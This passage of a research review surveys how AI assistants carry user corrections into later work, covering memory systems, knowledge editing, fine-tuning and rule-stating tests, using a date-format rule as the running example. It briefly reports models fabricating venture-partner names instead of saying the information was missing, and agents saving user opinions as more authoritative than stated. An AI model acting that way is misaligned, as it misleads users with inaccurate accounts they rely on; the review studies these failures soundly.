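TellOnce must also decide which corrections to keep. "For this refactor only, add no dependencies" should expire with the task, while "in this project, do not add new dependencies" should last but apply only within the project. Zhou and colleagues tested this step with 192 instructions. TellOnce rejected all 48 temporary ones and held back all 24 that were unclear about when they applied. It stored 113 of the 120 lasting ones, but two judge models agreed that it had captured the behavior, scope and conditions faithfully in only 105.

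These instructions were all in words. TellOnce bases every rule on the user's own words, so it would probably store nothing if the user changed a date without comment, whereas CIPHER would infer a preference from the edit alone. TellOnce therefore risks under-applying the user's rule, while CIPHER risks over-applying it.

An assistant's note can also state an opinion more firmly than the user did. In *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested agents that write their own notes, using simulated users who mentioned questionable opinions. In 38.8% of runs, the agent recorded the opinion with more authority than the user had given it, for example as a fact or a standing procedure. When the next conversation was in a different domain, answers relied on the opinion in 43.4% of runs if the agent had saved it and in 17.8% if it hadn't.

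Once such a note exists, correcting the agent in conversation may not be enough. In one of the two agent frameworks, later failures fell from 36.3% to 33.6% when the user took the opinion back, and to 30.3% when the user asked the agent to correct or delete the note. The study tested opinions rather than corrections, but a user whose date rule has spread to data files faces the same problem. Scope also includes whose preference it is. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) describes agents that applied one user's preference to other people or to a shared decision.

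### Corrections about how to do the work

Yang and Liu (2026), in *ProcessPrefBench*, studied preferences that are harder to describe and check than date formats, such as what evidence to use or how to organize an analysis. They built 66 cases from three months of real conversations, collected from two people who used the same reading and discussion app. Each case pairs an earlier conversation that reveals a preference with a later task that doesn't mention it.

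The user whose preference was involved judged each case on two separate criteria, and it had to pass both. The user's words in the earlier conversation had to support a lasting rule, which excluded factual fixes and requests that concerned only that conversation. The rule also had to be one that would improve the answer to the later task, so a shared topic wasn't enough. This procedure is useful for any correction test.

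A judge model scored how well each answer followed the preference:

- **0:** The preference is absent or contradicted.
- **1:** The answer follows it only superficially or in one place.
- **2:** The preference changes the answer's reasoning, organization, conclusion or delivery.

In one case, a user had told the assistant that what mattered about products was who used them and how. Six weeks later, the user asked about a hiring platform for AI agents. An answer that just named "enterprises" as the platform's users would score 1. To score 2, an answer had to explain the platform's design in terms of those users' goals or constraints.

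Yang and Liu tested DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen-Max and GPT-4o, scoring them on a scale from 0 to 2. Giving the models the full earlier conversation raised the average score by 0.204 points compared with giving them only the new task. Having each model summarize the preference and then telling it to apply the summary raised the score by 0.244 points. The difference between the two methods could easily be chance. Both gains are small, and even DeepSeek, the best of the three, reached only 1.23 with its summaries.

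The hiring-platform case shows how a summary can fail. In the earlier conversation, the assistant had also proposed rating the credibility of data sources. All three models recorded this proposal as the user's preference and left out the interest in users. DeepSeek then followed its summary and filled its answer with credibility ratings. A test that checked only whether the model had acted on its memory would have counted this as a success.

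Fabricated evidence became more common with both kinds of memory. The judge flagged it in 5.8% of answers without memory, 10.1% with the full conversation and 10.4% with the summary. One user had told the assistant to look up a name and give it, instead of explaining how to find it. Later, the same user asked which partner at a venture firm had led each of about 15 investments. The material didn't include this information, but DeepSeek named a partner for every company, and named different partners for some of them on a second try. It followed the rule about giving names when it should have said that the names weren't available.

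This increase depends on the judge model, which called answers unusable much more readily than the two people who reviewed a sample. One of the benchmark's two users is an author, and 52 of the 66 cases come from a single user. The researchers supplied the relevant conversation every time, so the models never had to retrieve it. Because the preference was meant to apply in every case, the benchmark has no similar cases where it should be ignored. Scores fell when Yang and Liu told the models to use the summary only if it was relevant, but the benchmark couldn't show whether that caution would have prevented mistakes in such cases.

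### Preferences that differ between work and home

*Why Bother Me Again?* tests whether an assistant applies a preference only in the context where it belongs. Li and colleagues simulated four users, each with 14 preferences about how an assistant should behave, such as how much it explains or whether it asks before acting. Each preference has one setting for work and one for personal life, and the two differ in 18 of the 56 combinations of user and preference. Over 99 sessions covering four months, the simulated users never named a setting and only reacted to what the assistant did. At each test point, the assistant had to choose a setting and then act on it.

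| Memory | Right setting | Right in both contexts, where they differ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.6% | 21.8% |
| Mem0 | 50.0% | 22.2% |
| MemOS, another memory system | 50.0% | 19.9% |
| Search over the raw messages | 49.9% | 20.8% |
| One file that the assistant reads in full | 59.2% | 14.4% |

These are averages over four models, and random choice would score 45.2% in the middle column. The three systems that search their memory did no better than having no memory. When Li and colleagues inspected samples of what these systems put in the prompt, they found an applicable preference in only 7 of 334 cases, compared with 60 of 111 for the file.

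In one case, a user objected to an unrequested reminder. All the systems stored the objection, but when a similar situation arose, the search over raw messages returned the reminder and not the objection. Similarity search is good at finding messages on the same topic, but a correction often concerns behavior that the new request doesn't mention. *MemAudit* (2026) also reports that stored evidence often failed to reach the prompt. Retrieval gets harder as notes accumulate. When Zhou and colleagues enlarged TellOnce's library from 47 to 497 rules, the share of relevant rules it selected fell from 93.3% to 80.0%.

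The file makes the search unnecessary, but models using it sometimes applied a preference in the wrong context. After one user asked in a personal session to do one task at a time, three of the four models did the same in a work session where the user wanted related topics organized together. The drop from 21.8% to 14.4% is weak evidence by itself, because it is little more than one of the 18 pairs.

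When Li and colleagues put the correct setting directly in the prompt, the models chose it almost every time. But for five settings, including short answers and hidden reasoning, the models followed the setting in only 60% of the replies where they had chosen correctly. One model, for example, chose to hide its reasoning and then added a section with three reasons. PairPref found a similar difference between choosing a reply and writing one.

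### Finding the stage that failed

The same idea of supplying the missing information can divide an assistant's errors among the stages. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (2026) describes a method that tests the model three times on the same cases: with its normal memory, with the right stored note placed in the prompt, and with the original event in the prompt. If *A* is the share of correct answers in each condition, then

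retrieval loss = *A*(right note) − *A*(normal memory)

storage loss = *A*(original) − *A*(right note)

remaining loss = 1 − *A*(original).

The three losses add up to the total error. Suppose the assistant writes the month in words in 50% of newsletters with its normal memory, 75% when given the right note and 90% when given Monday's edit itself. Of the 50-point error, retrieval accounts for 25 points, the note for 15 and the model's use of the correction for 10. In the study, retrieval caused 81% of the loss in a system that searched for passages but only 6% in one that kept notes, so which stage to repair depends on the system. Storage loss can also be negative, since a clear note may work better than an unexplained edit.

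The tester should do this calculation separately for look-alikes, where better retrieval can make the result worse. An assistant that doesn't find its date note will leave a data field alone, but one that finds the note has to recognize the exception. *Mem2ActBench* (2026) reports a related shift with stronger memory systems, where more of the remaining failures came from information that the system retrieved but the model didn't use.

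### Simulated and real users

PRELUDE, *Why Bother Me Again?* and TellOnce's frozen-memory test all used language models to play the user. This lets testers repeat hundreds of sessions under the same conditions, and they know the intended rule because it is in the simulator's instructions. Li and colleagues based their users on characters from two television comedies, changing the names so that the assistant couldn't recognize them.

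Simulated users may teach an assistant better than real users would. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on the same 165 customer-service tasks. People left things out, and 29% of their messages were short, compared with 1% of those from GPT-4o as a simulated user. Simulators generally gave more information at once and complained less. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators.

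*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) also found that an agent's success rate varied by up to nine points depending on which model played the user. Both studies concern customer service, so the effect may differ in size for corrections. But if the simulator states the whole rule, the assistant doesn't have to infer it.

Zhou, Guo and colleagues compared TellOnce's simulator with real correction histories from five researchers. The simulator identified 95% of the moments when a researcher had made a correction, and it made no correction at 94% of comparable moments when the researcher had made none. But its corrections expressed the researcher's actual preference only 67% of the time.

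Records of real corrections are also incomplete. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) covers 20,574 coding sessions but can only count problems that developers mentioned, and developers often fix small errors themselves without telling the agent. *SWE-chat* (2026), another collection of real coding sessions, separates corrections from rejections, where the user just undoes the work, and from reports that something is broken. A rejection shows that the user was dissatisfied but may reveal nothing about the rule. Researchers also can't determine from logs what the user meant, which is why Yang and Liu had users judge their own cases, though this limited them to two users.

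For a date test, a few real users could make the original edits in their own way and then confirm the rule and its exceptions. The tester can replay those edits to every assistant and use simulated users only to add more cases. Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend having people repeat a smaller set of the simulated tasks to see whether the agents still rank in the same order.

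## Corrections trained into the model's weights

A developer can also fine-tune the assistant on the corrected meeting sentence. The correction then applies in every later conversation, and no software has to store or retrieve a note. But the example is no longer in the model's context when it writes a newsletter. Training usually repeats an example many times, which can make the model memorize its exact wording. Because the same weights produce everything the model writes, training on dates can also change its answers on other subjects.

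### Four measures from knowledge editing

Researchers in knowledge editing work on a similar problem. They change one fact in a model's weights, such as which team a footballer plays for, without retraining the whole model. *Editing Large Language Models* (2023) uses the term "editing scope" for the inputs whose answers an edit should change. Researchers usually evaluate an edit with four measures, each corresponding to a question about the date rule.

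| Measure | Question about an edited fact | Question about the date rule |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Does the edited question get the new answer? | Is the date in the meeting sentence right? |
| Generality | Do rewordings of the question get the new answer? | Is the date right when the meeting sentence has other wording? |
| Locality | Do answers outside the scope stay the same? | Do data fields, file names and unrelated texts stay the same? |
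| Portability | Are facts that follow from the edit also right? | Are dates right in invoices and newsletters? |

*Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2023) illustrates portability with an edit that changes who is president of the United States. The edited model should then also name the new president's party.

These measures don't fit a correction test perfectly. Generality covers only rewordings, which test a short transfer distance. Locality tests often use questions unrelated to the edit. One benchmark item changes whom Grete Stern married, then checks the model's answer to a question about when a clock tower in London was built. A date test also needs prompts about data fields, where the rule doesn't apply, and C3PO's training included such near-scope prompts for the same reason. Locality also compares the model's answer with its own earlier answer, so a model that wrongly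 spelled out months in data files before the correction would get a perfect score if it kept doing so.

### One edited fact and its consequences

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduces RippleEdits, a benchmark for checking what else changes when a fact is edited in a model. One edit gives the musician Prince an invented sibling, Nicholas Carminowe.

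| Category | Question after the edit | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Subject aliasing | Who is a sibling of Prince Roger Nelson (Prince's full name)? | Nicholas Carminowe |
| Logical generalization | Who is a sibling of Nicholas Carminowe? | Prince |
| Compositionality I | What do Prince's siblings do for a living? | now includes Carminowe's profession |
| Compositionality II | Who are the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | now includes Carminowe |
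| Preservation | Who is another sibling of Prince? | still Tyka Nelson |
| Relation specificity | Who is Prince's mother? | unchanged |

A model can pass the aliasing question by attaching the new name to Prince. The next three questions require it to combine the new fact with something else it knows.

Cohen and colleagues tested three editing methods, ROME, MEMIT and MEND, on models such as GPT-2 and LLaMA. They scored only edits that had worked, and only questions about facts the model had known beforehand, so missing knowledge can't explain the errors. Accuracy on aliases was at least 86.8% in every setting, but averaged only 38% to 66% across all six categories. When MEMIT edited facts about popular subjects in GPT-2, accuracy was 100% on aliases, 6.7% on logical generalization and 24.3% on relation specificity. Those edits would have looked completely successful on a test made only of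 paraphrases and aliases.

The researchers also tried putting the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", without changing the weights. With LLaMA, this scored 29 points higher on average than ROME. Even with this method, GPT-3 scored only 31% to 69% on logical generalization, depending on the set of facts.

Of 200 sampled wrong answers from LLaMA after ROME edits, only 20.5% were the old answer. In 45%, the model gave no answer, for example by writing "unknown", and the rest were wrong in a new way or unrelated to the question. A date test should also separate old errors from new ones. If a newsletter still has its date in digits, the model has under-applied the rule, while a wrong month shows that training has damaged something.

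#### Newer editing methods

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested ten methods on three models in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*. Every method made at least 93% of the requested edits. The table gives the percentages for LLaMA3, with the two compositionality categories combined. JNO, the method the researchers propose, plans the changes to related facts together.

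| Method | Requested edit | Logical generalization | Compositionality | Aliases | Relation specificity | Preservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 96.3 | 53.8 | 37.3 | 58.2 | 36.1 | 36.1 |
| AlphaEdit | 99.2 | 60.5 | 43.2 | 62.6 | 55.7 | 41.4 |
| JNO | 96.2 | 72.1 | 58.2 | 73.3 | 72.4 | 63.8 |

In a separate analysis of five editing methods on GPT-J, an average of 62.5% of the facts that should have changed after an edit did change, but 64.7% of the facts that should have stayed the same became wrong.

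Even these scores may overstate how much the models inferred, because every method received some related facts to change and others to preserve along with each edit. This is like training an assistant on a few newsletters and data fields as well as the meeting sentence.

Scores from different studies of RippleEdits are also hard to compare. *SUIT* (2025) reports that AlphaEdit got 100% on aliases, 21% on logical generalization and 0% on Compositionality II, which is very different from the scores in the table above. That study made 100 separate edits, whereas Huang and colleagues made 839 in sequence. Many studies also leave failed edits out of the later scores. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), this left between 18 and 99 of the 100 edits, depending on the condition, so the scores cover different sets of facts. If a date test includes several corrections,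 the tester should report the in-scope score for all of them as well as for those that succeeded.

### How standard tests overstate success

Until recently, papers reported success rates near 100% for most editing methods. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, tested this with QAEdit, a set of 19,249 ordinary questions. They edited the correct answers into Llama-2-7b-chat for questions it had got wrong, then asked the same questions again. Six methods averaged 38.5% success, compared with about 96% in earlier reports.

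Most of the difference came from how earlier studies tested the answers, though the questions were also slightly harder than those in older benchmarks. Many earlier studies used teacher forcing, in which the test gives the model the question and the correct answer, and checks whether it predicts each word of that answer from the words before it. If the correct answer is "3 April 2026", the model is given "3" and has to predict "April". A model that would have written "03/04/2026" on its own could still pass, because the test supplies the start of the correct answer.

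Earlier tests also cut off the model's answer at the length of the correct one. After one edit, a model gave Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen as the first winner of the Nobel Prize in physics, then kept repeating his name. Another answered "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd" where the target was "April 1st". Both answers count as correct if the test checks only the first few words.

The researchers made the test more realistic one step at a time, using 3,000 questions and Llama-3-8B. FT-M fine-tunes a small part of the model, and WISE stores its edits in an added memory module. Each row in the table includes the changes from the rows above it.

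| Test | FT-M | ROME | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard editing test | 100.0% | 98.5% | 90.8% |
| Instructions precede the question | 93.7% | 93.0% | 83.8% |
| The model continues from its own words | 80.0% | 85.1% | 59.2% |
| A judge model decides whether the answer is right | 75.1% | 78.3% | 48.2% |
| The model decides when to stop | 52.8% | 55.6% | 10.8% |

Letting the model finish its answer caused the largest drop for all three methods. For a date correction, the assistant should therefore write the whole newsletter, and the tester should read past the first date.

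Sequential edits did much more harm. After 1,000 of them, the average success rate was 9.3%, and only 21.3% of the answers to unrelated questions stayed the same. FT-M, the simplest method, did best at 40.5%. A developer who trains in one correction after another should therefore retest the earlier ones.

These experiments used models with seven or eight billion weights, and editing methods have improved since. But *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (Jung, Son and Lim, 2026) still found a large gap on LLaMA-3.1-8B. After a long series of edits, AlphaEdit scored 91.2% with teacher forcing but 60.4% when the model wrote its own answers. It scored 7.9% on questions that required combining an edited fact with others. The paper's own method scored 83.0% when the model wrote its own answers, but only 18.4% on the questions that required combining facts.

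### Editing a rule in three forms

A date convention is a rule, so the closest work on model editing is about editing rules. In April 2026, Wang, Zhao and colleagues extended a benchmark called RuleEdit from 80 to 200 rules of mathematics and physics in *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models*. They altered each rule and wrote it in three forms. One of the rules, before it was altered, is that the geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product.

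| Form | Altered rule |
|---|---|
| Formula | *G* = √(*a* + *b*) |
| Description | Take the square root of the sum of the numbers |
| Instance | The geometric mean of 16 and 9 is √(16 + 9) = 5 |

By the ordinary rule, the instance would be 12, so a model can't get it right from prior knowledge.

Rule understanding measures whether the model gives the altered rule consistently in all three forms, and instance portability measures whether it applies the rule to numbers. Existing methods scored low on both. On Qwen2.5-7B, MEMIT succeeded on 97.2% of the edited prompts but scored 36.5% on instance portability and 20.3% on rule understanding. Across all four models, the highest rule understanding score by an existing method was 29.1%, from the prompt method, which puts the altered rule in the context.

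To find out why, the researchers distorted the name of the rule in the model's input and then restored the original signal one layer at a time. Restoring early layers brought back the right answer for formulas and descriptions, while restoring middle layers did so for instances. Their method, DMLE, therefore edits the corresponding layers for each form. With Qwen2.5-7B, it scored 85.5% on rule understanding and 63.5% on instance portability. It was much weaker on LLaMA-3-8B, where even the edited prompts succeeded only 54.2% of the time and rule understanding was 45.9%.

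Most of DMLE's improvement in rule understanding comes from training on all three forms rather than from its choice of layers. The existing methods received one form at a time. When Wang and colleagues trained on all three forms in one fixed group of layers, rule understanding on Qwen2-7B rose from MEMIT's 19.6% to 82.5%, and DMLE added only another five points. The choice of layers mattered more for instance portability, which rose from 39.9% to 50.6% with all three forms in the fixed layers and to 64.6% with DMLE.

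DMLE's training included all the forms, so a high score for agreement among them is weak evidence that a model worked out one form from another. The comparison with the prompt method is also unfair, because that method saw only one form. If a developer trains an assistant on the comment "Write the month in words in text for readers", the tester should check whether it follows the rule in new sentences. If the developer trains it on edited sentences, the tester can ask it to state the rule. If the developer trains it on both, neither check shows whether the assistant inferred one from the other.

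#### Several versions of one statement

More varied training can also help, even when it adds no information. In *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, Guo, Mao and Guo (2026) studied models that fill in hidden words in any order instead of writing from left to right. An edit fitted to a single sentence had only a weak effect on rewordings and reversed questions. They then fitted each edit to several versions of its sentence, each with different words hidden, including some where the model had to recover the subject from the new answer. Accuracy on reversed questions rose from 22.4% to 63.2% in one model and from 20.3% to 83.6% in another. Published methods for ordinary left-to-right models gained less than three points.

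### Does a model generalize better from the prompt or from training?

Experiments on this question seem to give conflicting results. In *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) used the partial exposure test, which distinguishes following a simple rule from relying on overall resemblance. They trained small transformers from scratch on artificial items with two features, only one of which determined the label. The models always followed this rule when the examples were in the training data. When the examples were in the context, the models relied on resemblance instead, choosing equally often between the labels of the two examples that a new item resembled.

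The difference isn't built into all transformers. A pretrained language model with 70 billion weights partly followed the rule from context, while one with seven billion did so less and one with one billion hardly at all. Small transformers also learned to follow rules from context when their training included tasks that required it. The researchers didn't test learning from weights in the large model because that would have required controlling its training data.

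Lampinen and Chaudhry fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on invented facts and tested whether it could use them in another form. For example, the training data described Daphne Barrington as the director of an invented film, and a reversed question asked who directed the film. The fine-tuned model got almost none of the reversed questions right. It preferred names that had appeared as answers in training, whatever the question. With all the facts in its context, the same model got nearly all of them right. A date correction could fail similarly if the trained model favors "3 April 2026" over the date it is given.

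Fine-tuning did better when the facts formed a larger structure. In a set of 110 renamed categories of animals and objects, the fine-tuned model answered some reversed questions correctly, perhaps because other facts supported the same answer. Putting the facts in context still worked better overall, but it helped little when the model was given only one fact about a category and had to infer the rest.

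*Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* compares the two methods on artificial grammars, using 18 pretrained models. A model passed if it gave valid new strings a higher probability than strings with one error. Given the same number of examples, fine-tuning usually did better, and with enough examples every model became almost perfect. When the researchers changed some of the grammar's rules, the two methods did equally well only on the grammar most like the original. It isn't clear that a higher score on the changed grammars would be better, since a model that has learned one grammar exactly need not accept another.

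| | Chan and colleagues | Lampinen and Chaudhry | Artificial grammars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models trained | Small, from scratch | One large pretrained model | 18 pretrained models, up to 13 billion weights |
| Material | Items with two features | Invented facts | Strings of symbols |
| Test | Which feature decides a new combination | Facts that follow from the training data | New strings from the same grammar |
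| Learning from weights | One-feature rule | Often fails on new forms | Usually better |
| Learning from context | Resemblance, though less so in large pretrained models | Usually better | Varies by model |

These results are compatible because the tests measure different abilities. A fine-tuned model can learn to continue a pattern very well and still be unable to use a trained fact in another form. Chan and colleagues' results from weights also come from models that learned only the test's own categories, which is quite different from changing a few habits of a finished assistant. According to the grammar study, earlier comparisons often used unequal numbers of examples or stopped fine-tuning too soon.

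To test a date correction, the tester should give both versions of the assistant the same edits and test cases. Invoice sentences show whether the model continues the pattern. A question such as "How should I write dates in a letter?" shows whether it can use what it learned in another form, though the model could also answer well from general knowledge of style.

#### Training on what the model can infer

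Lampinen and Chaudhry also combined in-context learning with fine-tuning. They put the training data in the model's context, had the model write rephrasings, reversals and other inferences, and added these texts to the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning on the expanded data worked better than fine-tuning on the original data in most tests, and in many cases it also worked better than in-context learning.

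A developer could do the same with a date correction. The assistant reads the edit, writes examples with invoices and data fields, and trains on them. But it writes the examples from its own guess at the rule, so if it wrongly assumes that the rule covers file names, the training will reinforce the mistake. The tester should write the held-out cases independently and have the user check a sample of the training examples.

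### Learning a rule after memorizing examples

A model that only repeats the corrected sentence after training may still be able to use it later. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, Wu, Das and colleagues (2025) first made models memorize pairs of invented names joined by a meaningless symbol. From these pairs, the models could learn that Gene Finley and Cody Ross belonged together, but not that one was the other's mother. They then fine-tuned the models on some of the pairs with a real question, such as "Who is Gene Finley's mother?"

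After Qwen2.5-1.5B memorized 100 pairs of names for each of five relations, it answered 36% of ordinary questions about them correctly. After one training pass over 50 of the pairs with a single question wording, its accuracy was 76% across ten new wordings. Its accuracy on unrelated questions hardly changed, so it wasn't simply producing one name in a pair whenever it saw the other.

The researchers varied how many times they trained the model on pairs of books and authors before the second stage, and found that more memorization led to better generalization.

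| Passes over the pairs | Pairs recalled | Accuracy on new wordings after the second stage |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 48% | 35% |
| 6 | 100% | 89% |
| 10 | 100% | 98% |
| 20 | 100% | 98% |

Even a single pair in the second stage, repeated eight times, raised accuracy on new wordings to about 75%.

The gains were much smaller when the model had to reason with the pairs. For the mother relation, accuracy on reversed questions rose from 0% to 26%, and only after the model had practiced reversing some of the other pairs. Accuracy on questions that combined two relations rose from 14% to 36%. With the facts in the prompt, the model scored 100% on the reversed questions and 95% on those that combined two relations.

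The memorized pairs didn't contain the rule. The second stage taught the model what the symbol meant, and it then applied that meaning to pairs it already knew. A date correction is different because a new invoice has a date that the model hasn't memorized. The experiment therefore shows only that heavy memorization needn't prevent a model from learning a rule later, not that repeating the meeting sentence would teach the rule.

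A tester can check whether memorizing the corrected example helps or hinders learning the rule. Suppose a model trained on the meeting sentence still writes invoice dates in digits. The developer then briefly trains both this model and a copy that never saw the meeting sentence on the comment "Write the month in words in text for readers". If the model that memorized the sentence now handles invoices better than the copy, the stored example helped it learn the rule. If it does worse than the copy, or spells out months in more data fields, the stored example interfered with learning the rule.

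## Asking the model to state the rule

Suppose an assistant writes the month in words in every test invoice and newsletter and leaves every data field unchanged. The tester asks what rule it is following, and it answers, "In text for readers, I write the month in words for dates in 2026." Every date in the test was in 2026, so the test couldn't distinguish this rule from one that applies to every year. The tester can add dates in 2025 and 2027 to check whether the assistant still writes the month in words.

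It is best to ask after the behavioral test, in a separate copy of the conversation, because stating a rule can change the model's later answers, sometimes for the worse. In *Think Through a Bottleneck*, a 2026 study of rule induction, models had to work out the rules of unfamiliar languages from a few examples. A method that made them write down a rule and refine it often did worse than a plain prompt, perhaps because the written rule left out small details.

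The question should be open, such as "What rule do you follow for dates in my texts?" Listing possible rules or asking about data fields would give the model a hint. The table shows how to interpret the answer together with the test results. A "wrong" rule here is any rule other than the intended one, even if it fits the user's edit.

| Stated rule | Behavior | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
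| Right | Right | The model learned the rule or already knew the convention | Compare with the uncorrected baseline |
| Right | Wrong | The model can describe the rule but doesn't apply it reliably | Find out which cases fail |
| Wrong | Right | The test cases don't separate the two rules, or the model can't describe what it does | Add cases where the two rules give different answers |
| Wrong | Wrong | The model learned a rival rule, or no stable rule | Check whether the errors match the stated rule |

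### Right answers with unintended rules

*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) compares solvers' answers with the rules they state on ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles about simple concepts such as "above and below". Each puzzle shows a few colored grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the change and apply it to a new grid.

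The researchers tested OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. In the text condition, the models received each grid as rows of numbers, with an arbitrary number for each color. In the image condition, they received pictures. Each reply had to contain the rule and the finished grid.

The team graded the rules by hand as intended, unintended or incorrect. An unintended rule is a rival rule that fits all the examples but misses the concept. In one puzzle, the right answer is the color in the middle of the row. Claude's rule was to find the numbers that occur least often and return the second smallest, which happened to give the right color. When four people independently graded a sample of 192 rules, pairs of graders agreed on about 85% of them on average.

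The table gives the percentage of puzzles with a correct grid and the percentage with the intended rule when the models could also run Python code. The text figures for intended rules follow from the study's breakdown of correct and incorrect answers.

| Model | Text: correct grid | Text: intended rule | Image: correct grid | Image: intended rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6 | 57.3 | 29.2 | 40.0 |
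| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4 | 46.0 | 5.8 | 23.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0 | 57.5 | 6.9 | 14.4 |

When the puzzles were presented as text, o3 solved about 20 percentage points more of them than Claude but stated the intended rule no more often. About 27% of o3's correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule. Averaged across concepts, about 30% of all the models' rules that fit the text examples were unintended, including rules given with incorrect grids. The share was 71% for puzzles about which shape is at the top or bottom of a stack.

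People solved 73% of the puzzles, and only about 7% of their correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule. The comparison is rough, because the graders couldn't classify 19% of the rules people gave with correct grids, and nobody collected rules for incorrect grids. People also saw the puzzles as pictures, and they might have used number tricks too if they had seen numbers.

With images, all three models stated the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid, so accuracy understated how well they had identified the rules. They often misread the size of a grid or the position of an object, and o3 made such errors in about half of its answers. Similarly, an assistant that reads a scanned invoice could write "8 August 2026" for 07/08/2026, which is the right format but the wrong day. The tester should score the format and the day separately.

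Many of the unintended rules relied on the color numbers, so Beger and colleagues replaced the numbers with symbols such as "?" and "&" in ARC-AGI-1, a related set of puzzles. GPT-5.2 scored 77% and 81% in two runs with the numbers, but 63% and 67% with the symbols. This drop is consistent with the model relying on the numbers, though rows of symbols may also be harder to read.

### Trying to disprove a guess

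A model that can ask questions has another way to eliminate rival rules. In 1960, the psychologist Peter Wason studied how people do this by telling participants that 2, 4, 6 fitted a hidden rule and having them propose other sets of three to find it. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen et al., 2026) reports that only 6 of the 29 participants announced the correct rule on their first try, though 21 eventually did. Someone who suspects "even numbers increasing by two" and tries 8, 10, 12 will hear that it fits but won't learn whether the guess is too narrow.

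*FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) turns this into a word game. The hidden rule might be "animals", while the three starting examples all come from a narrower category, such as vertebrates. On each of up to 20 turns, the model either proposes three new items along with its current guess at the rule, or gives a final answer.

Twelve models played 100 games each. GPT-5.2-Chat found the rule in 75% of its games, GPT-OSS-120B in 68%, and the best model that didn't reason at length before answering in 41%. Models that more often proposed items they expected to fit their guess tended to find the rule less often (rank correlation −0.78). Such items made up 27% of GPT-5.2-Chat's proposals and 66% to 82% of proposals from the models that didn't reason at length.

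If the guess is "vertebrates" and the rule is "animals", every vertebrate fits. Only something outside the guess, such as a beetle, can show that the guess is too narrow. When a guess is too broad, the useful test is a case inside it. The same applies to a model that asks the user about dates:

| Model's guess | Uninformative question | Question that can disprove the guess |
|---|---|---|
| Only meeting dates in prose (too narrow) | Should another meeting date be in words? | Should an invoice date in a letter be in words? |
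| Every date everywhere (too broad) | Should an invoice date in a letter be in words? | Should the date in this data field be in words? |

Bertolazzi and colleagues chose the starting examples so that first guesses would usually be too narrow, which favors testing cases outside the guess. Chari and Pattanaik (2026), in *Wild Guesses and Mild Guesses in Active Concept Learning*, found that looking for the most informative test helped with rules that had exceptions but did worse on simple rules than testing cases expected to fit the rule.

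The correlation also doesn't prove that trying to disprove a guess causes success, since stronger models may do both more often. Jhaveri and colleagues provide better evidence from a similar number game, where they prompted models to consider opposites or a complementary rule. Among the models that reasoned before answering, average success rose from 42% to 56%. Without that reasoning, one of the two prompts lowered success in three of five models.

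Newer models still make this kind of mistake. *TwinLab-Bench* (2026) tests whether models can design experiments in simulations of real laboratories. Claude Opus 5.5's most common experimental error was accepting an explanation without running a test that could distinguish it from the alternatives.

### Letting the model ask the user

A correction test can include a version that lets the model ask about doubtful cases before the held-out cases begin. The user answers only "words", "digits" or "I don't mind", so the answers don't reveal the whole rule.

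Two good questions are enough to identify the intended rule among the five date rules compared earlier. If the model asks about the date 25/12/2026 in an invoice sentence and the user answers "words", only "all dates in prose" and "every date everywhere" remain. The user's answer to a second question, about a data field, then shows which of the two is intended.

The model should ask the user about particular cases instead of asking them to approve a general rule. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) avoids asking users to approve rules because non-experts can't be expected to judge whether a formal rule captures exactly what they want. Users also find it hard to think of unusual cases in advance, so *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023) proposed having the model question them.

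The tester can record three things:

- whether the model asks anything when the edit leaves the rule unclear
- how many rival rules each answer eliminates
- how much selectivity improves compared with the same model when it can't ask

The test cases should differ from those in the questions. It also helps to give the same questions and answers to another copy of the model that didn't choose the questions. If that copy does equally well, the information in the answers explains the improvement. Needless questions should count against the model, because approving every date saves the user little or no work compared with writing the dates.

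Some models may never ask for clarification unless the prompt invites them to. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten models 1,000 questions, 575 of them ambiguous, such as "Who was the president?" without a year. Most models recognized 60% to 80% of the ambiguous questions when asked to judge whether each one was ambiguous. But they nearly always answered when simply given the questions, and even the models that asked for clarification most often did so for only about 5% of the ambiguous ones.

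The recognition scores somewhat overstate the models' ability to spot ambiguity, because many models also called clear questions ambiguous. The models date from 2023 to 2025, so current assistants may ask clarifying questions more often. A tester should run the date test both with and without an invitation to ask questions, since users rarely give one.

### Whether the model uses the rule it states

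In the ConceptARC study, the stated rule matched the finished grid in over 90% of the answers the researchers could check, whether or not the grid was right. This is good evidence that the model is consistent within a reply. But it doesn't show that the model would follow the stated rule elsewhere, because the model wrote the rule and the grid together, and many rules can produce the same grid.

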